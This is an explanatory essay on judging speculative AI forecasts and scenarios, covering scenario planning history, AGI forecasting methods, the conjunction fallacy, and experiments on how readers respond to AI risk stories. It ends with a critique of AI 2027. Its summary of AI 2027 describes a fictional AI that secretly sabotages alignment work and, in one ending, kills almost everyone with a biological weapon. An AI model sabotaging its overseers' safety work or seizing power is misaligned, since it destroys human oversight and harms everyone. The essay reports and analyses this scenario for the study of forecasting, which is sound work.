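# Reasoning in speculative AI forecasts and scenarios

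## Scenarios, forecasts and the tests for judging them

Speculative writing about artificial intelligence (AI) describes what the technology may do to economies, governments and human life over the coming years and decades. Researchers, company executives, investors and philosophers write it. It comes in three forms, and one text often mixes them.

A scenario describes a course of future events presented as possible or plausible, but not necessarily likely. For example, in 2030 a company hands its research to AI systems, a rival government finds out, and a crisis follows. A scenario is flawed if its events are impossible or incoherent. A forecast is a claim with a probability or range that can later be scored, such as a 30% chance that AI does most AI research by the end of 2030. A forecaster is poorly calibrated if the things he calls 90% likely happen only half the time. An argument moves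 from premises to a conclusion. For example, AI that can do research can improve its successors, and companies will build it because it pays, so human control over the technology will weaken. An argument fails if a premise is false or the conclusion does not follow.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that does most economically valuable work at least as well as people do. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental work. Alignment is the fit between an AI system's goals and what people want from it, or the work of producing that fit. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Definitions of existential risk vary, so two people who give the same percentage for it may be talking about different events. Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies AI scenarios, counts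 permanent disempowerment and dystopia as well as extinction.

### The scenario tradition

Scenario writing began as a tool of Cold War planning. According to the magazine *strategy+business*, Herman Kahn, a defence analyst at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, started telling brief stories in the late 1940s about how hostile nations might use nuclear weapons. Planners had few real crises of this kind to study, so Kahn (1967), in *The Use of Scenarios*, recommended using invented ones as artificial case histories. He told critics who found them unrealistic that a scenario "is not used as a predictive device". He valued plausibility but put limited trust in it, because events have repeatedly unfolded in ways that most observers would have dismissed beforehand. He also conceded that a scenario may be of little help with possibilities it leaves out.

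Kahn's text comes from *The Year 2000*, a book he wrote with Anthony Wiener. The book also contains technology forecasts, and Muehlhauser (2016) evaluated some of them half a century later in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*. Nobody can grade the book's scenarios that way, because Kahn never said how likely they were.

Businesses adopted the method around 1970. Millett (2009), in *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios?*, traces this to two corporate planners who approached Kahn, Ian Wilson of General Electric and Pierre Wack of the oil company Royal Dutch Shell. Both men turned the scenario from a path of events into a picture of an end state. Wilson's team attached rough probabilities to its four futures for the American consumer market. Wack's team refused to attach any to its two futures for oil, and Wack's practice prevailed. According to *Three Decades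 of Scenario Planning in Shell* (2005), Wack complained that forecasts go wrong exactly when a firm most needs them. Forecasters usually assume that tomorrow will resemble today, so they miss large shifts.

Planners in Wack's tradition gave two further reasons for leaving numbers out: a probability looks more precise than anyone's knowledge of the future, and it leads managers to favour a single scenario. Some asked managers to treat all scenarios as equally likely, which is inconsistent with rejecting probabilities, because "equally likely" is one. Millett answers that readers rank scenarios anyway, and tend to favour the ones that suit their company's culture and wishes. He argues that having to state a number forces them to explain the ranking. His evidence is experience from more than a hundred projects, mostly with a probabilistic method that he had helped to develop, so he isn't neutral,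 but his point about readers is still hard to dismiss.

In *A Faster Way to Build Scenarios That Yield Strategic Insight*, Ramirez, Lang and colleagues give the current Oxford version of the rule, which is that a good scenario is "plausible, not probable". Shell officially follows the rule, warning investors in *The 2026 Energy Security Scenarios* (2026) that its scenarios are not predictions and may include events that are only remotely possible. One of the three scenarios is "normative", meaning that Shell's planners fix the outcome, a limit of 1.5°C on global warming, and work out how the world might get there. Yet one of Shell's key messages is that the scenarios indicate that net-zero carbon emissions are likely, which is a claim about probability despite the warning to investors.

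Planners have long treated scenarios as forecasts. Wack later claimed that his 1972 scenarios had let Shell foresee the oil price rise of 1973–74. *Ghost in a Shell* (2021), a history based on the scenario archives, treats this story as part of a myth. According to the same history, Shell also passed its first scenarios to British and American policymakers to alert them to the threat from OPEC, the cartel of oil-exporting countries. A planner can deny that a scenario is a prediction and still use it to persuade people, or take credit for it as a prediction if events later match it. Whatever a text is called, the tests for forecasts apply where its author says something is likely or asks readers to act as if it were.

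Readers also can't infer likelihood from the mix of scenarios in a set. *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), began with nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI speeds up AI research at least threefold. These allow 2⁹ = 512 combinations. The team discarded those it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest into about ten storylines. It said it left out worlds in which powerful models are free to download and no large-scale misuse follows because misuse matters more to policymakers, not because such worlds are unlikely. The team considered assigning likelihoods and decided against it. The balance of grim and cheerful storylines in such a set therefore reflects the team's priorities and is no evidence of the odds.

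### How people now forecast AGI

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, RAND, April 2026) reviews the field. Language models drafted most of its text, and the researchers directed, checked and revised it. Four quantitative methods dominate the field.

| Method | What forecasters do | A result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert survey | Ask AI researchers for dates or probabilities | Median of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task (2023 survey) | Answers change with the wording |
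| Crowd forecasting | Pool many people's predictions, with rewards for accuracy | About 2033 on the platform Metaculus (early 2026) | The platform needs a checkable definition of AGI, which sets a lower bar |
| Compute-centric model | Estimate how much computing AGI needs and when developers will have it | Ajeya Cotra's median: about 2050 in her 2020 report, about 2040 in her 2022 update | Estimates of the brain's computing power differ by orders of magnitude |
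| Trend extrapolation | Extend a measured series | Time horizon doubling about every seven months, 2019–2025 | Cannot foresee a break in the trend |

The time horizon in the last row is the length of task that an AI completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Alongside these methods, Sarma and colleagues list scenario writing and the spending of large technology companies, which amounts to an implicit forecast. Their main example of a scenario is *AI 2027*, a 2025 account of AI systems that take over AI research. It returns to Kahn's original form of scenario, which describes a path of events.

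These dates depend heavily on definitions. In the 2023 survey, the median was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. Sarma and colleagues put little trust in any particular date but much more in the trend, since surveys, crowds and models have all moved towards earlier years. This agreement is evidence, but weaker than it would be if the forecasts were independent. Sarma and colleagues note that forecasters share social networks and incentives, and can share errors too.

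### Conjunction and conditional probability

The conjunction rule is a long-standing check on any story about the future. Two claims together can never be more probable than either claim alone (P(A and B) ≤ P(A)), because every future in which both A and B happen is also a future in which A happens. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, call this perhaps the simplest law of probability, but found that people's intuitions often break it.

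Suppose a story has five steps and each has an 80% chance of following from the ones before. The chance of the whole story is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. With ten such steps it is about 11%. A reader who finds every step plausible may still have no good reason to expect the ending. Sarma and colleagues record this as the sceptics' standard complaint about detailed AI scenarios. Defenders reply that critics of a detailed story have to name the step they reject.

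Multiplying the probabilities of a scenario's steps requires conditional probabilities, meaning the probability of each step given that the earlier ones have happened. For two events, P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A), where P(B | A) is the probability of B given A. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI automates AI research by 2030, and a 50% chance that a government takes over a leading AI company by 2031. If the two events are independent, the chance of both is 25%. If automated research would alarm governments enough to raise the chance of a takeover to 80%, the chance of both is 40%. Critics who multiply unconditional probabilities can make almost any scenario look absurdly unlikely, while authors who assume that each step brings about the next overestimate the chance of the whole scenario.

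Another error is to treat the probability of one path to an outcome as the probability of the outcome itself. The 33% above belongs to one path. If the same ending also comes about in 30% of the futures where that path fails, its total probability is 0.33 + 0.67 × 0.30, or about 53%. Small risks also add up when they are repeated. As Convergence Analysis points out, a 1% risk of catastrophe each year comes to about 63% over a century. Before multiplying probabilities, it therefore helps to ask whether the outcome requires every event on a list or only one of them. Much of the disagreement over AI catastrophe is about whether disaster requires every event and survival only one, or the reverse.

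### Reference classes

Forecasters usually start with a set of past cases, called a reference class, and use it to find how often an outcome usually occurs, called the base rate. An insurer estimating the risk of a house fire can look at thousands of similar houses. Convergence Analysis observes that nobody can count how often humanity has survived the arrival of transformative AI, so people use a reference class of other events, and the forecast can depend on which class they choose.

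Forecasts of AGI can depend heavily on how the forecaster counts past attempts. One method in the RAND review, which the researcher Tom Davidson developed, builds on Laplace's rule of succession, an eighteenth-century formula for estimating the chance of an event that has not happened yet. In its simplest form, after *n* failed trials the chance of at least one success in the next *m* trials is *m* / (*n* + *m* + 1). If a trial is a year of AI research, about 70 have passed since the Dartmouth workshop of 1956, often taken as the field's beginning, so the chance of AGI in the next ten years is 10/81, or 12%. If a trial is instead a doubling of the computing power that goes into the largest AI systems, and we suppose for illustration that 60 doublings have happened and 20 more will happen in the next decade, the chance is 20/81, or 25%. In Davidson's more careful version, such choices move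 the central estimate from the middle of the century to as early as the 2030s.

Historical analogies have the same weakness, though less visibly, because their conclusions depend on the reference class the author chooses. Sempere (2023), in *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk*, compares advanced AI to the industrial revolution, which changed a great deal without outrunning people's ability to adapt. Someone who compares AI to encounters between a more capable species and a less capable one will expect something far worse. Estimates of the speed of change vary too. Factories took two to four decades to turn electricity into productivity gains across the sector, while ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, but the first figure measures how long an industry took to reorganise and the second how quickly people signed up for a product. A base rate deserves trust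 to the extent that it stays similar under other reasonable reference classes, and an author who offers only one class has not checked this.

### Scores and dates

A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would count against it. Forecasts meet this test best. A common measure of their accuracy, the Brier score, squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not. An 80% forecast scores 0.04 if the event occurs and 0.64 if it does not, and lower is better. Judging a forecaster takes many resolved questions, because even events with an 80% chance should fail to occur one time in five. Sarma and colleagues stress that there are no resolved questions on AGI itself. Forecasts of intermediate steps provide some of the missing evidence.

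Scenarios are harder to prove wrong than forecasts, because a claim that something could happen may be true even if it never does. Warnings are also hard to judge because people may act on them, and a disaster that governments averted leaves a similar record to one that was never coming. An author can fairly say that a predicted disaster was averted only if they can point to the action that averted it.

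Readers can misunderstand a forecast's dates by confusing the modal year with the median year. The modal year is the single most likely year for an event, while the median year is the one by which it is as likely as not to have happened. For example, a forecaster might give AGI a 10% chance of arriving in 2027, 14% in 2028, 11% in 2029, 8% in 2030 and 7% in 2031, and spread the other 50% over later decades and "never". Her modal year is 2028 and her median is 2031. Forecasts about AI often have this skewed shape, because an event can come only a little sooner than expected but a great deal later. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, said in 2024 that human-level AI would take several years if not a decade, and added that the distribution had a long tail. A scenario writer who sets the story in the modal year has picked the most likely single year, but in the example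 above the event has only a 24% chance of having happened by the end of that year.

### Parsimony and the burden of proof

Parsimony is the preference for the account that needs fewer independent assumptions to explain the same evidence. Part of it follows from the conjunction rule, under which adding detail to a claim, however vivid, cannot make it more probable. "AI causes a catastrophe by 2040" is at least as probable as "an AI escapes from an American laboratory in 2029 and causes a catastrophe by 2040". The rule also applies to reassuring stories, so "there is no catastrophe" is at least as probable as "there is no catastrophe, because regulators step in".

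The claim that "nothing bad happens" may depend on many assumptions, so it should not be accepted by default just because it is short. AI might stop improving before it becomes dangerous, companies might solve alignment in time, or governments might restrain the companies that have not. Any one of these might be enough, but each needs its own support. Ramirez and colleagues call the future that managers already assume without having written it down a "ghost scenario". Business as usual is often a ghost scenario, and it seems free of assumptions mainly because nobody has listed them.

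The same care applies to trends. Sarma and colleagues say they largely assume that investment and improvement in AI will continue, and they list what could stop this, including a technical plateau, tighter credit and a public backlash. In 1995, predicting that computer chips would keep improving at their usual pace was a bold claim about engineering, but anyone who predicted that the improvement would stop that year needed a reason why it would stop then. Extending a trend usually takes fewer assumptions over a short period than over a long one, because trends of this kind do end.

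The side with the burden of proof must give reasons before others accept its claim. Sceptics of AI catastrophe often say that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. Karnofsky (2021), in *Forecasting transformative AI*, accepts the maxim but replies that AI on the scale of the industrial revolution within a few decades is a less extraordinary claim than it sounds. People who fear catastrophe argue that anyone who builds a machine more capable than its makers must show that it is safe, as a drug company must before it sells a medicine. Each side benefits from placing the burden on the other, because it can then count any remaining uncertainty in its own favour.

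But the drug rule restricts what a company may do; it isn't an estimate of how likely a drug is to be poisonous. Regulators keep untested medicines off the market because a mistake could do serious harm, even though many of those medicines would turn out harmless. Sarma and colleagues note that military planners likewise prepare for a war over Taiwan even if they think it improbable. High stakes can justify demanding proof of safety from AI companies, so a person can consistently make that demand while putting the chance of catastrophe at 2%.

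## What detailed stories do to judgements of probability

People often break the conjunction rule by judging a prediction more probable when it includes an extra event. Tversky and Kahneman named this error the conjunction fallacy. In their best-known example, an invented woman called Linda is 31, single and outspoken, and as a philosophy student she cared deeply about discrimination. They asked 142 students whether Linda was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. About 85% chose the feminist bank teller, although every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. The students apparently judged how well each description fitted Linda, and adding "feminist" improves the fit.

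### Forecasters and the invasion of Poland

A plausible cause in a story about the future can have the same effect as Linda's feminism. In July 1982 Tversky and Kahneman tested 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations that year. The geometric mean, which a few very high answers distort less than an ordinary average, was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together. Two more pairs of questions gave similar results.

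| Who answered | Outcome | Added cause | Outcome alone | Outcome with cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasters | US and Soviet Union suspend relations | Russia invades Poland | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| Forecasters | US oil consumption falls 30% | Oil prices rise dramatically | 0.22% | 0.36% |
| Students | Flood in North America drowns over 1,000 people | Earthquake in California | 2.2% | 3.1% |

A causal link between details seems to matter more than the number of details. Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 students about a man picked at random from a health survey, and 58% thought it more probable that he had had a heart attack and was over 55 than that he had had a heart attack. When the question was about one man's heart attack and an unrelated man's age, the share fell to 29%. Each fact was as probable as before, but the age no longer helped to explain the heart attack.

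Their explanation is that people find it easier to judge how likely an effect is given its cause than how likely the two are together. A Soviet invasion of Poland was unlikely, but it might well have led to a diplomatic break, and that high conditional probability raises people's estimate of the chance that both would happen. In related problems about crimes, a motive made an act seem more probable if it explained the act, was fairly likely in itself and was not obvious. Skilled scenario writers supply reasons of this kind for each event in the plot.

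Tversky and Kahneman designed their problems to produce errors, so the error rates don't show how often readers go wrong in ordinary life. In the Polish test, the higher estimate was more than three times the lower one, but the gap was only a third of a percentage point.

### Tetlock's scenario exercises

Imagining several futures made political experts' forecasts less accurate in a test by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, although consultants who sell scenario planning often say it cures overconfidence. Tetlock reported the results in his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), and the economist Bryan Caplan summarises them in *Mind Wide Open*, on the blog Bet On It. The experts imagined a range of futures for Canada, including its break-up, and for the Japanese economy. Before the exercise, their probabilities for the alternatives added up to about 100%, as they should when exactly one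 of them will happen. Afterwards, the average total for Canada was 158%. Accuracy fell because the experts had raised their probabilities for events that then didn't happen.

Tetlock attributes this to the way the exercise breaks a vague possibility into specific ones. "Canada disintegrates" becomes a story in which Quebec secedes, the Maritime provinces cling to Ontario and Alberta considers joining the United States. Each path seems believable while the expert is thinking about it, and keeping all the other possibilities in mind is tiring. The expert therefore raises the probability of one path after another without lowering the rest.

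Tetlock divides experts into hedgehogs, who explain most things with one big idea, and foxes, who draw on many sources and are comfortable with uncertainty. He and Dan Gardner write in the online magazine Cato Unbound that foxes are often happy to answer "maybe". Foxes usually forecast better, but in this exercise foxes who specialised in the country concerned made the worst errors. They presumably knew enough to fill in the details of each path and were open-minded enough to take it seriously. Hedgehogs erred less because they scoffed at the odd possibilities. The most careful readers of AI scenarios may be prone to the same error as the foxes, since they are likely to be well informed and open to unusual ideas.

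Rescaling the estimates corrects part of the error. If a set of estimates adds up to 158%, dividing each by 1.58 brings the total to 100%, and a future rated at 30% drops to 19%. This removes the contradiction, but the forecaster still doesn't know which estimates had risen too far. According to Collins, in *Better forecasting*, Tetlock's later forecasting project taught some participants beforehand to develop scenarios while keeping the total for all options at 100%. The training took less than an hour a year, and Collins counts it as a rare case in which teaching people about their biases improved their judgement.

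### Which stories people write

Unlike the experts in Tetlock's exercise, who considered several futures, the public mostly encounters futures that somebody thought worth telling. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risks* (2002), called the resulting bias "good-story bias". If films, television and novels shape people's sense of what is realistic, people will overestimate the probability of futures that make good stories, because those futures feel familiar. His example of a future that nobody makes films about is humanity suddenly going extinct, without warning and without another civilisation replacing it. He thought this might be much more probable than human heroes driving off an army of robots, but it would be no fun to watch. Anyone who suspects this bias should raise their probability for boring futures and lower it for dramatic ones. Bostrom presented the bias as a reasonable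 suspicion, not an experimental finding, and described the evidence on how people misjudge risk as ambiguous.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argued in his 2007 essay *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* that correcting for drama is not enough, because a story cannot express a probability distribution. A forecaster can say that a weapon has a 30% chance of being a sword and a 20% chance of being a crowbar, but a novelist has to choose one. The novelist describes a single future and fills it with details, whether or not there is evidence for them.

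Fiction can also mislead people who don't believe it. Yudkowsky noted that nobody who had seen the *Terminator* films hid in a fallout shelter on 29 August 1997, the date of their nuclear war. Yet people cite the films in discussions of AI as if the war had happened on another planet and could serve as a precedent. Someone who asks whether AI will imprison people in capsules, as in *The Matrix*, has picked one of an enormous number of possibilities without evidence that it deserves attention. Yudkowsky thinks most of the work in answering such questions is finding the possibilities worth considering. His argument applies less to an author who makes forecasts first and then writes a story to illustrate them, though even that author has to choose one sequence of events.

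People rarely write about disasters that make poor stories, such as a sudden extinction, which leaves nobody to struggle, or a slow decline, which has no turning point. One of the AI specialists whom Field surveyed in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) complained that people expect a rogue AI and overlook "slow structural harms to society that accumulate". Similarly, a researcher interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022) said that the vivid thought experiments in popular books on AI are easy to talk about, but that this doesn't mean the greatest risk lies there. Experience does little to correct the neglect. Yudkowsky (2008) points out that people tend to treat the small hazards they have lived through as an upper limit, and that humanity has never lived through an extinction.

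The same problem affects dull successes, such as when engineers find a dangerous fault during testing, fix it and release the product a month late. Filmmakers rarely tell such stories, and these successes are also hard to narrate because they can come about in so many ways. Tversky and Kahneman warn that people who judge probability by imagining scenarios favour an outcome reached through one chain of likely steps, such as a plan's success, over an equally probable outcome that can happen in many unlikely ways, such as the plan's failure. This bias applies both to an AI's plot to seize power and to a company's programme for keeping its AI safe. Either plan could fail through many small mishaps that would not make a convincing story, so readers have reason to distrust stories in which either one succeeds.

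### Experiments on readers of AI narratives

Critics often say that writing about AI catastrophe distracts people from the harm AI does now, such as biased decisions and misinformation. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested this claim with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Each participant read five headlines with short introductions on one topic (existential risks, immediate risks or the benefits of AI), except for a control group, which read none. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were and how much these would matter.

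The headlines about existential risk raised ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Their effects on concern about present harms were mixed. Ratings of AI's capability to cause present harms rose by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, though the latter increase was not statistically significant after correction for the number of hypotheses. The main sign that the headlines distracted readers from present harms came in the second experiment, where readers rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That drop narrowly missed significance after correction, and the larger third experiment found a small, non-significant change in the opposite direction. Every group in the third experiment considered immediate harms more likely than existential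 ones.

Hoes and Gilardi therefore found no consistent evidence of distraction, a weaker result than their title suggests. Their capability question asked how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each harm, so a reader could give a higher rating after deciding that a catastrophe is possible, without thinking it much more probable. Headlines also contain little of the causal detail that misled the forecasters in Istanbul.

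Field used longer texts and a more expert audience. The 111 participants, mostly academic AI researchers, each read one of four randomly assigned passages. One came from *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's vivid account of AI's near future, one from an essay by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, and one from an older warning about technology by Bill Joy. The fourth was an ordinary news article about AI that avoided the subject of existential risk. Participants rated nine statements about AI before and after reading. Concern rose slightly, but the change wasn't statistically significant, and the vivid scenario had much the same effect as the news article. Field suggests that experts hold firm worldviews that a short text doesn't shift. But only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 per passage, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

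People new to the subject may be easier to persuade. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience at a Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nate Soares, the book's co-author, spoke for 13 minutes, then Greg Kestin questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes. The 89 people who answered both surveys estimated the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment if AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. Their average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Among the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, it rose by 12 points. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it.

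The event had no control group, the audience had chosen to come, and one of the researchers was the speaker whose persuasiveness the survey measured. Kestin and Soares also found that people, especially newcomers, became more confident, which they take as further evidence that the audience had updated its beliefs. But Tversky and Kahneman observed that detailed scenarios often give a false sense of insight, which would also make people more confident. A rise in confidence therefore cannot show whether the new estimate is better than the old one.

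Writing a story may affect people more than reading one. *The As-If Machine* (2026) reports two experiments with an AI system of the same name, which helps people write stories about their own lives under different government policies. One experiment was on science funding (1,007 people) and the other on the cybersecurity of satellites (894 people). Compared with reading an expert's short story on the same topic, writing with the system made the risk feel closer by 0.36 standard deviations for science funding and 0.38 for satellites, enough to move a person from the middle of the group to about the 64th percentile. Views on policy shifted less consistently, by 0.16 standard deviations for science funding and 0.54 for satellites. Feeling close to a risk is different from thinking it probable, and neither topic was AI risk. Still, the result may help explain why Tetlock's experts, who built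 their own scenarios, changed their judgements so much, while Field's, who read someone else's, hardly did.

The Polish test compared estimates for an outcome alone with estimates for the same outcome inside a story. None of these four studies made that comparison for an AI outcome, so they don't show how large the effect is for AI. The case that AI scenarios inflate probabilities therefore rests mainly on experiments about other subjects. Extending those results to AI is reasonable because the proposed mechanism does not depend on the topic.

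### Telling an illusion from a discovery

One objection to the conjunction experiments is that people may read the shorter option as excluding the added event. If "Linda is a bank teller" appears beside "Linda is a bank teller and a feminist", a reader may take the first to mean that she is not a feminist, and then it is no mistake to rate the second as more likely. Yudkowsky explains in *Conjunction Fallacy* that the Polish test avoids this problem because each group saw only one statement. Forecasters who had read nothing about an invasion had no reason to read "suspension" as "suspension without an invasion".

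Tversky and Kahneman also tested the objection. They changed Linda's shorter description to "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", and 57% of 75 students still rated the feminist bank teller as more likely. In a medical version, doctors ranked a pair of symptoms as more likely than the less probable symptom in the pair 91% of the time on average. When asked afterwards, 60 of 62 said they had assumed a patient with a single listed symptom might have others too.

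But the wording of a question matters. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argued that many such errors disappear when people think in frequencies instead of probabilities. Collins reviews the dispute in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*. Tversky and Kahneman had also found a large effect of this kind. When they asked students what percentage of men had had heart attacks, and what percentage were over 55 and had had heart attacks, 65% gave a higher figure for the second. The error rate fell to 25% when they asked how many men out of 100, and to 11% when they first asked how many were over 55. People can evidently follow the rule when the question makes it visible, which a story seldom does.

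A more serious objection is that a detailed story can rightly raise an estimate by revealing a path the reader had overlooked. Perhaps the forecasters who saw only "suspension" had not thought of Poland, and 0.14% was too low. The two groups' answers are inconsistent, but the experiment doesn't show which group was closer to the truth. Tversky and Kahneman accept that scenarios can both stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible. They also found that adding a motive raises the judged probability most when the motive isn't obvious, which is when the reader is least likely to have thought of it already.

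A reader can separate the two effects by working out how much the new route should add. Suppose she gives some catastrophe a 5% chance, and a scenario then shows her a route to it she had not considered. She thinks there is a 10% chance that events take this route, and a 40% chance of catastrophe if they do. The route contributes 0.10 × 0.40, or 4%. In the other 90% of futures her old estimate still applies, which contributes 0.90 × 0.05, or 4.5%. Her new total should be 8.5%. If the story leaves her feeling that the chance is 30%, the new route cannot account for that figure, because the total would be only 14.5% even if the route always ended in catastrophe. She would need some other reason, such as evidence in the text that her original 5% was too low.

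The increase should also remain when she reduces the scenario to the one causal link she had missed, without the names, dates and dialogue. If her estimate falls back, the details had raised it. She can then read or write an equally detailed story in which the catastrophe does not happen. If that raises her probability of a good outcome but her probability of catastrophe stays the same, her probabilities now add up to more than 100%, as those of Tetlock's experts did.

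## Choosing the storyline: AI 2027, AI 2040 and Machines of Loving Grace

Scenario writers have to choose one course of events from the many that seem possible, and they choose on different grounds. In *AI 2027*, a group of forecasters tried to follow the most likely path. Some of them later wrote *AI 2040: Plan A*, which follows the path they want governments to take. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, chose by subject in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, which describes what people could gain from AI if they get the dangers under control.

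### How AI 2027 got its endings

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes the next few years period by period, and eventually month by month. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, directs the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group. In the story a fictional American company, OpenBrain, comes close to automating programming in early 2027, and China steals its best model. OpenBrain's AI then does the research that produces better AI, which does the research faster still, and within about a year this "intelligence explosion" leads to superintelligence. Staff notice signs that the AI is sabotaging work on alignment, and a committee of company and government officials votes on whether to slow down. In the "race" ending OpenBrain carries on, and in 2030 the AI kills almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the "slowdown" ending OpenBrain switches to a safer design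 in time, and a small group of executives and officials ends up with most of the power.

The group wrote the months up to mid-2025 first, then the next period, and continued until they reached an ending. Then they threw the draft away and started again. Co-author Eli Lifland says in *50*, an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, that he wrote the first version in early 2024, more than a year before publication. The final text grew out of a draft from December 2024. Kokotajlo says in *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*, an interview with the journalist Jasmine Sun on jasmi.news, that more than 100 people commented on that draft. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, rewrote the story to make it more engaging.

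The AI 2027 team also ran about 25 war games, in which each player pursues the aims of a president, a company head or someone similar. When the writing reached the strangest months of 2027, they stopped to play some games and borrowed ideas from them. In one game, the players had advanced AI design a reliable lie detector. American and Chinese leaders could then check whether the other side meant to keep a treaty. The president could also test people for loyalty, which set off a coup and a countercoup. Kokotajlo says the team had not thought about such a machine before that game. War games can reveal consequences that a lone writer would miss, but they don't show how likely those consequences are.

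On Lawfare's podcast, Kokotajlo describes the events of *AI 2027* as the group's best guess, at each point, of what would most likely happen next. Lifland explains why they couldn't follow that rule strictly. If each month has a 3% chance of some extraordinary event, a story that always takes the most likely next step contains none, yet the chance of at least one over three years is 1 − 0.97³⁶, or about 67%. Because the most likely path is unusually uneventful, the group had to decide by intuition how many surprises to add. Lifland thinks they probably added too few.

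AI 2027 tries to give the most likely answer to the large questions, such as when AI takes off and whether it is misaligned. It then fills in details known to be improbable. JD Vance wins the 2028 presidential election because the story needed a winner and he was the best guess. Lifland recalls giving the AI's particular goals a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%. A reader can't easily tell the answers thought most likely from the improbable details.

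AI 2027 says that its race ending was written first, without aiming for any particular outcome, and that the other branch was added to also show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises. Lifland says the team tried for a while to write a version in which humanity survives even if alignment takes much longer than two or three months, but couldn't make the international politics believable. In the published branch a short delay is enough, so humanity survives partly by luck. Lifland adds that with only one ending, people might have thought the team was more confident of catastrophe than it was.

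The AI 2027 team's failure to write a sturdier happy ending is some evidence that one would be hard to achieve, given the fast progress and the rivalry with China already in the story. This evidence is weaker than it may seem, because undramatic successes are hard to narrate. The team also considered the race ending more likely, so the presence of two endings doesn't imply even odds.

Both endings also share everything up to the committee's vote, so neither shows a world in which AI progress is slow. Other groups start their scenarios from different premises. *AI Scenarios 2030*, from the British government's science office (GO-Science), builds five contrasting futures from different combinations of six uncertainties. The Centre for Future Generations' scenarios range from a new "AI winter", in which progress stalls, to an intelligence explosion.

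### The year in the title

When the group began writing, 2027 was Kokotajlo's median year for AGI. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) reports that by publication his median had moved to 2028, and the other authors' medians ranged from 2031 to 2035. The story stayed in 2027 because he still considered it the single most likely year. At the launch, Alexander added in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that it "would be annoying to change". Lifland confirms that moving the events by a year or two would have taken a lot of work. The group made its detailed date forecasts fairly late and did not use them to generate the plot. Lifland says the forecasts mainly explain the authors' reasoning.

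Alexander suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that about four out of five futures would be slower. Writing about such a scenario is reasonable, since governments should prepare for a one-in-five chance of something so important. But the title gives only a year, and some readers took it as the forecast. Kokotajlo says they heard "This is what's going to happen" when the group meant only its best guess. In November 2025 the authors added a note about modes and medians to the front page. In January 2026 the AI Futures Project published a post, subtitled "Correcting common misunderstandings", on how its forecasts had changed.

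The confusion also affected how people judged later changes of mind. Kokotajlo's median moved from 2028 to 2030 towards the end of 2025, then returned to about 2028 the next summer. Someone who took 2027 as his original forecast would have thought the first change was three years instead of two.

### Marcus's objection and the case for being specific

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, objects in *The “AI 2027” Scenario* that AI 2027 uses storytelling in place of evidence. He points to the five systems that drive the plot, Agent-1 to Agent-5. Each is far more capable than the last, but the scenario explains little about how anyone builds them. Agent-2 gets "smarter every day" by training on data that other copies of it produce. Marcus replies that this works for mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, but that nobody knows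 how to produce reliable data on, say, the effects of a 30% tariff. When the technology becomes hard to explain, the scenario cuts to the president's briefing, and readers learn about Agent-3 from politicians' discussions of it.

Marcus also checks the story against its own appendix, which gives three forecasts of when AI will surpass the best human programmers. Only one puts the chance of this by 2027 as high as 50%, and all three allow for much later dates. He concludes that the appendix shows only that such an AI could arrive by 2027, and that the thriller-like prose hides this.

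Marcus's own arithmetic is less convincing. He supposes that the story needs eight independent developments, gives each a 5% chance and multiplies them to get 0.05⁸, or about 4 in 100 billion. He offers no evidence for the 5%, and the developments are not independent, since a company that has automated programming is much more likely to automate AI research. If each step instead had a 50% chance given the earlier ones, the product would be about 0.4%. Both figures apply only to the complete sequence, and Kokotajlo agrees that the chance of "literally this scenario" is extremely small. Marcus himself says that if one development comes late, the rest of the timetable moves back, which might delay the catastrophe rather than prevent it.

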